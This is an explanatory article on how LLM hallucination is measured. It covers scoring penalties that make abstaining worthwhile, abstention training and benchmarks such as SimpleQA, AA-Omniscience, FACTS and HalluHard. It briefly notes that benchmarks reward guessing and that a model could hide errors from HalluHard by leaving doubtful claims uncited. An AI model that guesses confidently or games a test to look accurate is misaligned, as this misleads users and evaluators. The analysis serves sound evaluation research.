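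Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a program that memorises answers to short questions and returns an empty string for the rest. The data it needs grows exponentially with the length of the questions. A 27-character alphabet already allows more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters, so the program is impractical, and they do not propose it as a real system. They argue that when hallucinations cause problems in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, and the diagonal argument does not explain them.

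*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless restates the inevitability claim more strongly. It adds an argument from the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop running. No algorithm can solve this in every case, so a model that must answer yes or no will be wrong infinitely often. If it were wrong only finitely often, a lookup table could correct those cases and the problem would be solved. This argument is correct, but the model in the theorem cannot abstain. The paper's separate proof that every model fails on infinitely many inputs contains a slip. It selects models by the remainder when k is divided by k + 1. That remainder is always k, so the proof selects each model only once and guarantees only one failure per model. Xu and colleagues' construction does not have this flaw.

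### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that confabulation has persisted despite years of effort because most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess therefore never scores less than an abstention, and it scores more on average if it has any chance of being right. For example, guessing someone's birthday at random earns an average of 1/365 of a point.

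Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions. One abstains on the other 40 and scores 60%. The other guesses, gets four right and scores 64%, so it ranks higher despite making 36 false statements. Retrieval does not remove this incentive, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever a search finds nothing useful.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but may still score "I don't know" lower than a fair answer containing hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues doubt that more hallucination tests would help much while the main leaderboards reward guessing.

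Arithmetic shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under this marking scheme. It is less certain that this is why current chatbots confabulate. That explanation assumes developers train and select models to do well on such benchmarks, which is plausible, but the paper does not measure how much confabulation results. Vempala describes the work as "entirely theoretical".

### The penalty that makes abstention worthwhile

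The remedy is to take points off for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has probability q of being right, answering earns q − k(1 − q) points on average, which is positive only when q is greater than k/(1 + k). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the examiner sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives k = t/(1 − t).

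| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.20 | +0.60 | +0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | +0.20 | +0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 |

The September 2025 text of the paper mistakenly gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which would make answering worthwhile above 67% confidence.

Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used penalties of this kind, as does AA-Omniscience, a recent AI benchmark. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it and developers need not agree on one penalty for every use. They also want established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, to adopt the scheme.

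An evaluator could then check whether a model abstains more as the threshold rises, and whether its remaining answers are accurate enough. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. This check doesn't require the model to state a percentage, but the model still needs some signal of when it is likely to be right.

### Training models with the penalty

There is some evidence that models have such a signal. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports experiments on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The researchers first measured its confidence on multiple-choice questions without an option to abstain. When they added that option, the earlier confidence predicted when the model would abstain.

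Getting a model to follow a stated threshold has been harder. Wu and colleagues trained one with the t/(1 − t) penalty and put a different threshold in each prompt, but its hallucination rate barely changed with the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traced this to the training algorithm, GRPO, which samples several answers to a question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. If half the answers in a group are abstentions and half are wrong, the rewards are 0 and −1 at t = 0.5, and 0 and −9 at t = 0.9. GRPO converts both pairs to +1 and −1, so the larger penalty has no effect. The threshold changes the result only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and such groups were rare.

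He and colleagues removed the division. Because very large penalties then made training unstable, they also gradually scaled down all the rewards at high thresholds, which does not change when answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining. They tested a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on eight mathematics, science and factual-knowledge benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstentions rose from about 19% to 49% of questions, and accuracy on the remaining questions rose from about 68% to 81%. The model clearly responded to the threshold, but 81% is well short of the 90% specified in the prompt.

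Developers can also train with one fixed penalty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, which make answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, just as t = 0.5 does. Before this training, the model gave wrong answers at high reasoning effort to 41% of the test questions on which it had abstained at low effort, compared with 12% afterwards.

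A third approach is to have the model state its confidence and let the user or the software apply a threshold. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by averaging the penalised score over a range of thresholds. In one version, a right answer with stated confidence p scores 1 − (1 − p)² and a wrong one scores −p². At 80% confidence, these scores are 0.96 and −0.64. If q is the true chance of being right, the expected reward is 2pq − p². This is highest when p equals q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers the expected reward. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) extends the idea to a family of rewards that weight the thresholds differently.

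In another test, the penalty produced no consistent gains. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), trained Qwen3-14B with penalised rewards in four ways, but each run used only 504 questions, so this is weak evidence against the method. They had more success when they left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. On the TriviaQA question set, the selector released answers to 30.9% of questions, compared with 20.2% for a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence. The error rate among released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%.

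They then applied the selector, without adjustment, to a different set of questions, NQ-Open. The selector again did better than the simpler filter, but releasing no answers at all would have earned a higher penalised score. The automatic grader accepted only exact matches with a list of reference answers, so it may have marked some correct answers as wrong.

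## Tests of factual recall without sources

Researchers can use a closed-book test to measure how often a model guesses and how often it abstains. The model gets a set of short factual questions without documents or a search tool, so it has to rely on what it learned in training. Each question has one checkable answer, such as a date, a name or a number. A second language model, called a model grader, compares each reply with a reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. Some tests also allow "partially correct".

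Current models get most easy questions right, so test designers choose obscure facts. Error rates on these tests are therefore probably much higher than most people would see with everyday questions. These rates are useful for comparing models, but they do not show how often a chatbot is wrong in general.

### SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

In late 2024, Wei, Karina and colleagues at OpenAI introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 questions, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time scored below 50%. The researchers left open whether a model that improves on short answers also improves on long ones.

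SimpleQA soon became a standard test, but it had flaws. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025) found wrong reference answers and many near-duplicates, including 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded. About a third of all the questions asked for a date. The team cut the set to 1,000 questions. They removed questions that shared a source page, closely resembled each other, had conflicting sources, or relied on a page whose publisher restricted its use by AI companies. When choosing among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong.

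They also changed the marking. OpenAI's grader required a number to match the reference answer to its last significant figure, while the new one accepts a range. For example, 8,333 now counts as a correct answer to a question about UN Volunteers whose reference answer is 8,282. The new ranges alone raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5% to 58.4%. The same model's score then fell to 55.6% when they discarded 73 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly.

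The grader marks a hedged reply as incorrect if it settles on a wrong answer, and as not attempted if it lists several candidates without choosing one. If the question asked for Australia's capital, the grader would therefore probably mark "Perhaps Sydney, but I'm not sure" as incorrect, although the reply seems to fall outside the core of NIST's definition of confabulation.

The main score on both versions of SimpleQA is F1, the harmonic mean of two figures: the share of all questions a model gets right, and the share it gets right among those it attempts. It can be written as

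F1 = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

An extra attempt adds 1 to the denominator of F1 and, if it is right, 2 to the numerator. A guess therefore raises the expected score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. A model with an F1 of 56% gains on average from any guess that is more than 28% likely to be right, so the score rewards some guesses that are more likely to be wrong than right.

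Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, were about equally accurate on the SimpleQA Verified questions they attempted, at 55.9% and 54.1%. But Gemini attempted 98.9% of the questions and Claude 35.5%, so Gemini gave wrong answers to about 44 of every 100 questions and Claude to about 16. Gemini also gave more correct answers, and its F1 was 55.6%, compared with 28.3% for Claude. A user who wanted few false statements would still have been better off with Claude, despite its lower F1.

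Haas and colleagues report that models with search tools answer nearly every question on this test correctly. A closed-book score is therefore a poor guide to how well a chatbot answers the same questions when it can look them up. A model that can search still needs memory to know what to search for. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a question about MCP, a standard for connecting models to software. A model that doesn't recognise the abbreviation may search for "Multi Client Persistence" when the user means "Model Context Protocol".

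### The design of AA-Omniscience

The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience in November 2025 and released version 1.1 in October 2026. It covers 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. These topics are closer to professional work than those in SimpleQA, which includes questions about television episodes, or the closed-book part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which draws on subjects that interest many users.

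OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original 6,000 questions for *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) from reference works, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so GPT-5 changed it to ask for a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The researchers acknowledge that this method may favor models related to GPT-5. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries.

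The model is told to give only the answer and to admit when it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The instruction doesn't specify the penalty for a wrong answer, although Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests do so. How often a model abstains therefore depends partly on how it interprets "better". Most people don't include such an instruction when they ask a chatbot a question, so a model may guess more often in ordinary use.

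One question requires the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The grader marks "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect and "I'm not certain" as not attempted. The 2025 grading instructions were not entirely consistent. They accepted "100.2 million" where the reference was "100 million", but gave only partial credit to "28.1 million" where the reference was 28. They also marked "1.5" as incorrect when the question required the full version number and the reference was "1.5.0". Some of the errors in the results are therefore incomplete answers rather than false ones.

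Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy, along with 600 it had published, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected faulty ones. At launch, 86 models scored almost the same on a newly published sample as on the private questions, which shows that the sample is representative. Developers can now train on that sample, however, so the two sets of scores may diverge.

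### Four error rates from one set of answers

Let c be the number of correct answers, p partially correct, i incorrect and a not attempted. Jackson and colleagues define three metrics:

- **Accuracy** = c / (c + p + i + a)
- **Net score** = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- **Hallucination rate** = i / (p + i + a)

The net score, which the company called the Omniscience Index until version 1.1, ranges from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses one point, so answering is worthwhile only when a model is more than 50% confident. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have ranked fourth out of 36 models at launch.

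The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, so it leaves out every question the model got right. It differs from the share of all the model's answers that are wrong and from the share of its attempted answers that are wrong, which is i / (c + p + i).

On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference, 12%, is the share of questions it got wrong. It failed to answer 21% of the questions correctly, so its hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

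Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. The page's summary does not give its accuracy, but if it were 48%, Argon would fail to answer 52% of the questions correctly and would give wrong answers to 4% of those, or about 2% of all questions. Whatever its accuracy, a model with a 4% hallucination rate cannot be wrong on more than 4% of all questions.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Argon, if 48% accurate |
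|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 48 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 2 |
| Partially correct or not attempted | 9 | 50 |
| Net score | 67 | 46 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong among attempted answers, ignoring partial ones | 13% | 4% |

Fable has higher accuracy and a higher net score, but Argon has a lower hallucination rate, a smaller share of wrong answers across all questions, and a lower error rate among the questions it attempts. Fable is more useful to somebody who wants as many leads as possible and will check each one. Argon suits a system that acts on unchecked answers, provided a search tool or a person can handle the half of the questions Argon leaves unanswered.

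A heavier penalty for wrong answers would reverse the ranking by net score. If a wrong answer loses k points, Fable scores 79 − 12k and Argon 48 − 2k, so they tie when k is 3.1. By the formula k = t/(1 − t), that penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 76%. At a 90% threshold, where a wrong answer loses 9 points, Fable would score −29 and Argon 30. These calculations assume that both models' answers stay the same, but Fable might abstain more if the instructions stated the heavier penalty.

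### How a model can learn more and look worse

Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, is 20/50, or 40%. Its developers then teach it the answers to 25 of the questions on which it abstained. It now gets 75 right and the same 20 wrong, so its hallucination rate doubles to 20/25, or 80%.

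High hallucination rates are easy to misread. TechRadar reported a rate of 91% for Gemini 3 Flash in *Gemini 3 Flash is smart*, but also described the model as the most accurate in testing. Both can be true because the 91% applies only to questions the model did not get right.

Low rates can also mislead. LFM3-1.7B, a small model with 1.7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), has the third-lowest rate on the current list, at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models generally recall fewer facts, so this one probably has a low rate because it declines to answer most questions. That may be the right behavior for a small model connected to a search engine, but it is of little use to someone who wants an answer.

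Another Google model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has the lowest rate, which also rounds to 4%. In November, *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) called Carbon the frontier model "least likely to hallucinate". This description is fair, since a 4% rate means that Carbon is wrong on at most 4% of all the questions, compared with 12% for Fable.

The denominator also affects Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an overall ranking that combines nine tests. The index gives accuracy 10% of the weight and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%, and does not use the net score. Fable earns 7.9 index points for accuracy and 2.1 for its hallucination rate, about 10.0 in all. If Argon's accuracy is 48%, it earns 4.8 for each, or 9.6 in all. The two models would then be about 0.4 index points apart on these components, compared with 21 points in net score.

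The weighting can also lower a model's score when it answers more questions correctly. Suppose Fable correctly answered one more question in every hundred instead of abstaining. Its accuracy would rise to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because its 12 wrong answers would be out of 20 questions not answered correctly, rather than 21. It would gain 0.10 index points for accuracy and lose 0.14 for hallucination. This happens only to models that already answer most questions correctly and still make a fair number of errors. The effect is small, but the index would be more sensible if it replaced the hallucination rate with the share of all questions answered wrongly.

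### Scores that change when the model does not

In August 2026 the company replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna as the grader for AA-Omniscience, and also began using GPT-5.6 Luna to grade two other tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, and that the largest rise was 2.7 points. Those figures combine the effects of all the changes made that day, so they do not isolate the effect on AA-Omniscience. The index can also change only slightly when the result of a single test changes more, since a change of five percentage points in accuracy moves the index by only half a point at current weights.

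Removing easy questions lowers accuracy and net score. A model that gets 4,200 of 6,000 questions right and 900 wrong has an accuracy of 70% and a net score of 55. If the company removes 1,500 questions that the model answered correctly, accuracy falls to 60% and the net score to 40. The hallucination rate stays at 50%, because it counts only questions the model did not answer correctly. It could change if the company also removed or corrected questions the model had missed, as version 1.1 did for some ambiguous ones. Artificial Analysis warns that most models score lower on version 1.1 because the question set changed, not because the models got worse.

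Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who keeps a gallery of these results, records the date of each data pull. Raschka points out in *AA Intelligence Index* that scores from two versions of the index may differ because of the tests as well as the models.

Most leading models have an effort setting that controls how much they reason before answering. Fable's net score falls from 67 at maximum effort to 65 and then 64 at the next two settings down, while its accuracy falls from 79% to 78% and then 77%. More reasoning helps a little, even on questions that mostly test memory. For Google's models, the 4% for Argon is at high effort, the highest it offers, and the 4% for Carbon is at medium.

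These differences are small compared with the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Treating the 3,000 questions as a random sample of all those the company might have asked gives Fable's net score a 95% margin of error of about 2.4 points. Settings tested on the same questions can be compared more precisely, but a lead of one or two points between different models is not strong evidence that one is more reliable.

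Artificial Analysis also labels all three of these Fable entries "Default Fallback", a term it does not explain on the evaluation page. It may mean that another model answers some requests when Fable does not. If so, the 79% was measured on a combination of models, and results for Fable alone could differ.

### From barely above zero to 67

When AA-Omniscience launched on 16 November 2025, only three models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest at 4.8, with 36% accuracy and a 48% hallucination rate. Grok 4 and GPT-5 were slightly more accurate, at 39% each, but their hallucination rates were 64% and 81%. GPT-5's net score was therefore about −10.

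Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon reached a net score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* attributed this mainly to its accuracy of about 53%, 14 points above Grok 4's. At that accuracy, a net score of 13 means the model answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly, a higher share than Claude 4.1 Opus, which it had overtaken on net score.

Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, improved in a different way, with nearly all of its 20-point gain in net score coming from abstaining or giving a partial answer where the older model would have given a wrong one. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported that its hallucination rate fell by 38 percentage points, and Artificial Analysis listed its net score as 33. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of about 54%, hardly higher than before.

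| Top-scoring model | Version | Net score | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 1 | 4.8 | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 1 | 13 | about 53% | about 40% | about 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, early 2026 | 1 | 33 | about 54% | about 21% | about 47% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, late 2026 | 1.1 | 67 | 79% | 12% | about 57% |

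In about a year, the top model's share of correct answers more than doubled and its share of wrong answers fell by more than half. The last row is not directly comparable with the others because the questions and the grader both changed. But most models score lower on version 1.1, so the new questions probably make the progress look smaller than it was.

Fable's hallucination rate was nevertheless higher than Claude 4.1 Opus's, at about 57% compared with 48%. Out of every 100 questions, Claude 4.1 Opus failed to answer 64 correctly and gave wrong answers to 31 of those. Fable failed to answer 21 correctly and gave wrong answers to 12 of those. The questions Fable still misses are presumably harder on average, and it answers more than half of them wrongly instead of abstaining.

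Google's latest models abstain much more reliably. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits lower hallucination and better performance on agentic tasks for the model's rise to 53 on the Intelligence Index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. No model on the current list matches both Fable's 79% accuracy and Argon's 4% hallucination rate. A model that did would be wrong on fewer than one question in a hundred and have a net score of about 78.

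## Checking long answers against sources, in tests and in ordinary use

Each question in a closed-book test calls for one short fact. People also ask chatbots for summaries, explanations and advice that run to several paragraphs, and these answers often mix true and false statements. A single mark of right or wrong would hide that mixture, so researchers check the claims in an answer one by one.

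### Claim-by-claim checking

*FActScore* (Min et al., 2023) introduced the usual method for checking long answers. Min and colleagues split biographies written by language models into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, and checked each one against Wikipedia. The score is the share of these statements that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58% in 2023.

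Suppose a model writes this about an invented bridge:

> Alder Bridge is a stone footbridge over the River Wend. It opened in 1931. Ruth Hale, who also designed the town library, drew up the plans. The bridge closed in 2004 after a flood.

The checker first rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "It opened in 1931" becomes "Alder Bridge opened in 1931". The checker then searches for evidence and finds a local history page about a stone footbridge over the Wend. The footbridge opened in 1928 to Hale's design and closed in 2004 after a fire. The page does not mention the library.

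| Claim | Evidence on the page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Alder Bridge is a stone footbridge | Stone footbridge | Supported |
| It crosses the River Wend | Over the Wend | Supported |
| It opened in 1931 | Opened in 1928 | Not supported |
| Ruth Hale designed it | Hale's design | Supported |
| Ruth Hale designed the town library | Nothing | Not supported |
| It closed in 2004 | Closed in 2004 | Supported |
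| It closed because of a flood | Because of a fire | Not supported |

Four of the seven claims have support, so the paragraph scores 57%. A checker who treated the first two claims as one would get three out of six, or 50%. If somebody found a record of Hale's work on the library, the original score would rise to five out of seven, or 71%, without any change to the paragraph. A score therefore depends on how finely the checker splits the text and how much evidence the checker finds.

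The method also ignores what an answer leaves out. A model that wrote only "Alder Bridge crosses the River Wend" would score 100%.

Some evaluators report the share of answers that contain at least one error instead of the share of claims that are wrong. The two can differ a lot. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims has a 5% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 15 claims has a 14% chance.

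### Summaries and documents

The simplest way to check an answer is against a document the model has just received. Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, runs a leaderboard on which models summarise articles. A trained classifier called HHEM compares each summary with its article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries it flags. The test measures faithfulness to the article, so a true fact the model adds from memory counts as an error.

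In late 2025 Vectara switched to a new set of articles designed to challenge the strongest models of the time. The company does not publish the articles, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also means outsiders cannot check the verdicts.

Google's FACTS suite covers more ground. Besides the closed-book questions, called Parametric, it has a Grounding part, in which models answer from a long document, a Search part, in which they use a search tool, and a Multimodal part with questions about images. The overall score is the average of the four. *The FACTS Leaderboard* gives these results from its launch in December 2025, as percentages:

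| Model | Overall | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 69.0 | 46.1 | 76.4 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.1 | 74.2 | 46.9 | 63.2 | 63.9 |
| GPT-5 | 61.8 | 69.6 | 44.1 | 55.8 | 77.7 |
| Grok 4 | 53.6 | 54.7 | 25.7 | 58.6 | 75.3 |
| o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

All of these models now have successors, but the table still shows how little you can infer about one kind of accuracy from another. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on Search and 35% fewer on Parametric. It made about 20% more errors on Grounding, a gap larger than the margins of error. OpenAI's o3 did about as well as Grok 4 on Search and Parametric but far worse when it had to answer from a document.

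Gemini 3 Pro also did badly on Vectara's leaderboard, with a hallucination rate of 13.6% in late 2025, compared with 3.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a much smaller model. FACTS gives credit for factual knowledge, while a summary test gives credit for leaving out facts that the article does not contain. Gemini 3 Pro's higher rate may be partly because a model with more knowledge has more to add, though neither result proves this.

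### Conversations with citations

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder by using conversations instead of single questions and requiring the model to cite a source for each factual claim. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

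To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the first three subjects and drew up to five claims from each answer, for a maximum of 1,500 claims per subject and model. An automatic judge searches up to five times for the cited source and reads the relevant parts of its full text, including PDFs. Earlier judges often saw only the short extracts in search results, so they could reject a true claim whose evidence was deep in a document.

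The judge checks whether the cited source exists and is the right one, and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as hallucinated. In one example, a model cited the real SimpleQA paper but wrote that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. SimpleQA questions must have answers that should not change over time.

A true claim with the wrong citation also fails, so the benchmark measures attribution as well as factuality. It excludes uncited claims, so a model could keep some errors from being counted by not citing sources for its more doubtful statements.

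For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages, imports and functions, and counts the whole answer as hallucinated if it finds any. The average in the last row below therefore combines per-claim hallucination rates with a per-answer rate for programming.

| Hallucination rate, % | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
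|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search helped both models overall, but it barely changed GPT-5.2's results on legal questions or Claude's on programming. GPT-5.2 had the lower average without search, but Claude had the lower average with it.

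On the research questions, search cut wrong or nonexistent references from 38.6% of Claude's claims to 7.0%, and from 28.1% of GPT-5.2's to 6.4%. Most of the remaining failures were claims that cited a suitable source that did not support them. These made up about 23% of all Claude's claims and 46% of GPT-5.2's. Fan and colleagues suggest that choice of sources explains the difference between the two models. Claude cited more encyclopedic pages, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, which are often PDFs that the models could not open from a search result. If so, GPT-5.2 was citing papers whose full text it had not read.

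Errors on the citation tasks also became more common as conversations went on. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again later, probably because the model uses its earlier answers as part of the evidence. In programming, the error rate fell with each turn because the conversations moved from broad requests to specific fixes.

More reasoning did not consistently lower the rate. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46% with no reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% at medium effort and 26% at high. Claude's stayed at about 45% at every setting. Both models cited more sources as effort rose, which gave them more opportunities to make mistakes.

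### Why one model can rank first and sixth

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest hallucination rate on HalluHard and came sixth on FACTS. Its main weakness on FACTS was the closed-book part, where it answered only 30.6% of questions correctly. FACTS gives no credit for abstaining, and Opus 4.5 may have been as cautious as Opus 4 was on SimpleQA Verified. With GPT-5's closed-book score, it would have come fourth.

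HalluHard does not penalise models for making fewer claims, so a cautious model's rate improves if the judge finds a larger share of its claims supported. First place also means less than it seems, because HalluHard tested only OpenAI and Anthropic models with search. It left out Gemini's search because the judge could not open the links it returned. Without search, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar rates, at 60.0% and 61.9%.

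The choice of questions can affect the measured hallucination rate even more than the scoring does. Fan and colleagues note that the GPT-5 family had a rate of around 1% on LongFact, an older test of long answers, even without web access. GPT-5 Thinking's rate on HalluHard was 64.8%. LongFact's questions cover well-documented topics, and its usual grader accepts support from anything a search finds. HalluHard's questions are about obscure details, and the model must name a source that contains them. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often GPT-5 stated falsehoods to an ordinary user.

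### How often graders are wrong

Checking answers claim by claim is slow for people. Two postgraduate students took about ten hours to extract and check just over 120 claims from ten HalluHard answers, because they first had to understand the cited papers. Nearly all large tests therefore use a model grader or a trained classifier, and these make mistakes too.

The students first labelled the claims separately, then agreed on a joint set of labels. Fan and colleagues used this work to compare three automatic judges with people.

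| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's judge with the joint labels | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the joint labels | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE, an older judge that reads search extracts, with the joint labels | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All the judges were better at establishing that a paper exists than at deciding what it supports. The sample is too small to rank them with confidence, because a three-percentage-point lead over OpenAI's model amounts to about four claims. All the claims in the sample also come from one subject.

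Other comparisons give different results. OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card, the safety document published with the model, that its grader and human checkers agreed on 75% of claims. When staff reviewed the disagreements, they found that the grader had correctly caught more errors than the people had, so human labels are also an imperfect standard. In a much smaller test, *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life. He is the best available authority on that subject, but few topics have an expert with such complete knowledge. The strongest graders reached an F1 of 0.93 at identifying known errors, where F1 combines the share of flagged statements that are really wrong with the share of wrong statements that the grader flags.

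*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), by Vectara staff and university researchers, examines the problems with Vectara's own classifier, HHEM, and proposes an alternative called FaithJudge. FaithJudge is a language model that receives human-labelled examples of hallucinations before it marks a new summary.

Grader errors distort results most when few of a model's claims are wrong. Suppose a grader mislabels 10% of correct claims as wrong and 10% of wrong claims as correct. If 30% of the model's claims are wrong, the grader will report 34%, which is close enough for most purposes. If only 2% are wrong, it will report 11.6%, and most of the errors it reports will be false alarms.

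Missed errors are harder to notice than false alarms. If a grader marks fewer than 1% of claims as wrong, it must be raising very few false alarms, but it could still be missing many errors. If it catches only half of them, the true error rate could be as much as twice the reported one. A low published rate therefore needs evidence of how many known errors the grader catches, which overall agreement does not show.

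### Questions about things that are not there

Another way to test a model is to ask about something it never received. This avoids much of the grading problem, because any specific answer is unfounded. OpenAI removed the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts, and asked its models the questions anyway. In 2025 it reported that o3 gave confident answers about the missing charts 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 Thinking.

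A question such as "What is the highest value on the left-hand axis?" implies that there is a chart with a left-hand axis. If the chart failed to upload, any number the model gives will be invented, and the user may have no reason to suspect it. An ordinary accuracy test would even mark the number correct if it happened to be right.

Other tests remove only the fact in question. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) gives models long documents and asks 204 questions about figures missing from them. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 avoided inventing evidence every time, GPT-5.5 did so 98.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8, a fairly recent model from the same developer as Fable, did so only 81.4% of the time. Fable's result is marked "agentic", which usually means the model could use tools and work in several steps, so the comparison may not be equal.

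These results are encouraging for anyone who uploads reports and asks about them, but they do not show that a model will also abstain when its training data contains only a little about a fact. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and guessed more often on the real ones. The researchers attribute this to the training data, which contains nothing about an invented title but just enough about an obscure real one to prompt a guess. A test that uses only invented or missing items may therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

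### News answers marked by journalists

Audits of ordinary products are a useful check on test results. The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of fact from opinion.

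The study found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. That figure, often quoted in the press, covers more than confabulation. Sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attribution, affected 31% of answers. Accuracy problems, which included outdated information as well as invented details, affected 20%. More than half of the answers with a significant problem therefore had no significant accuracy problem.

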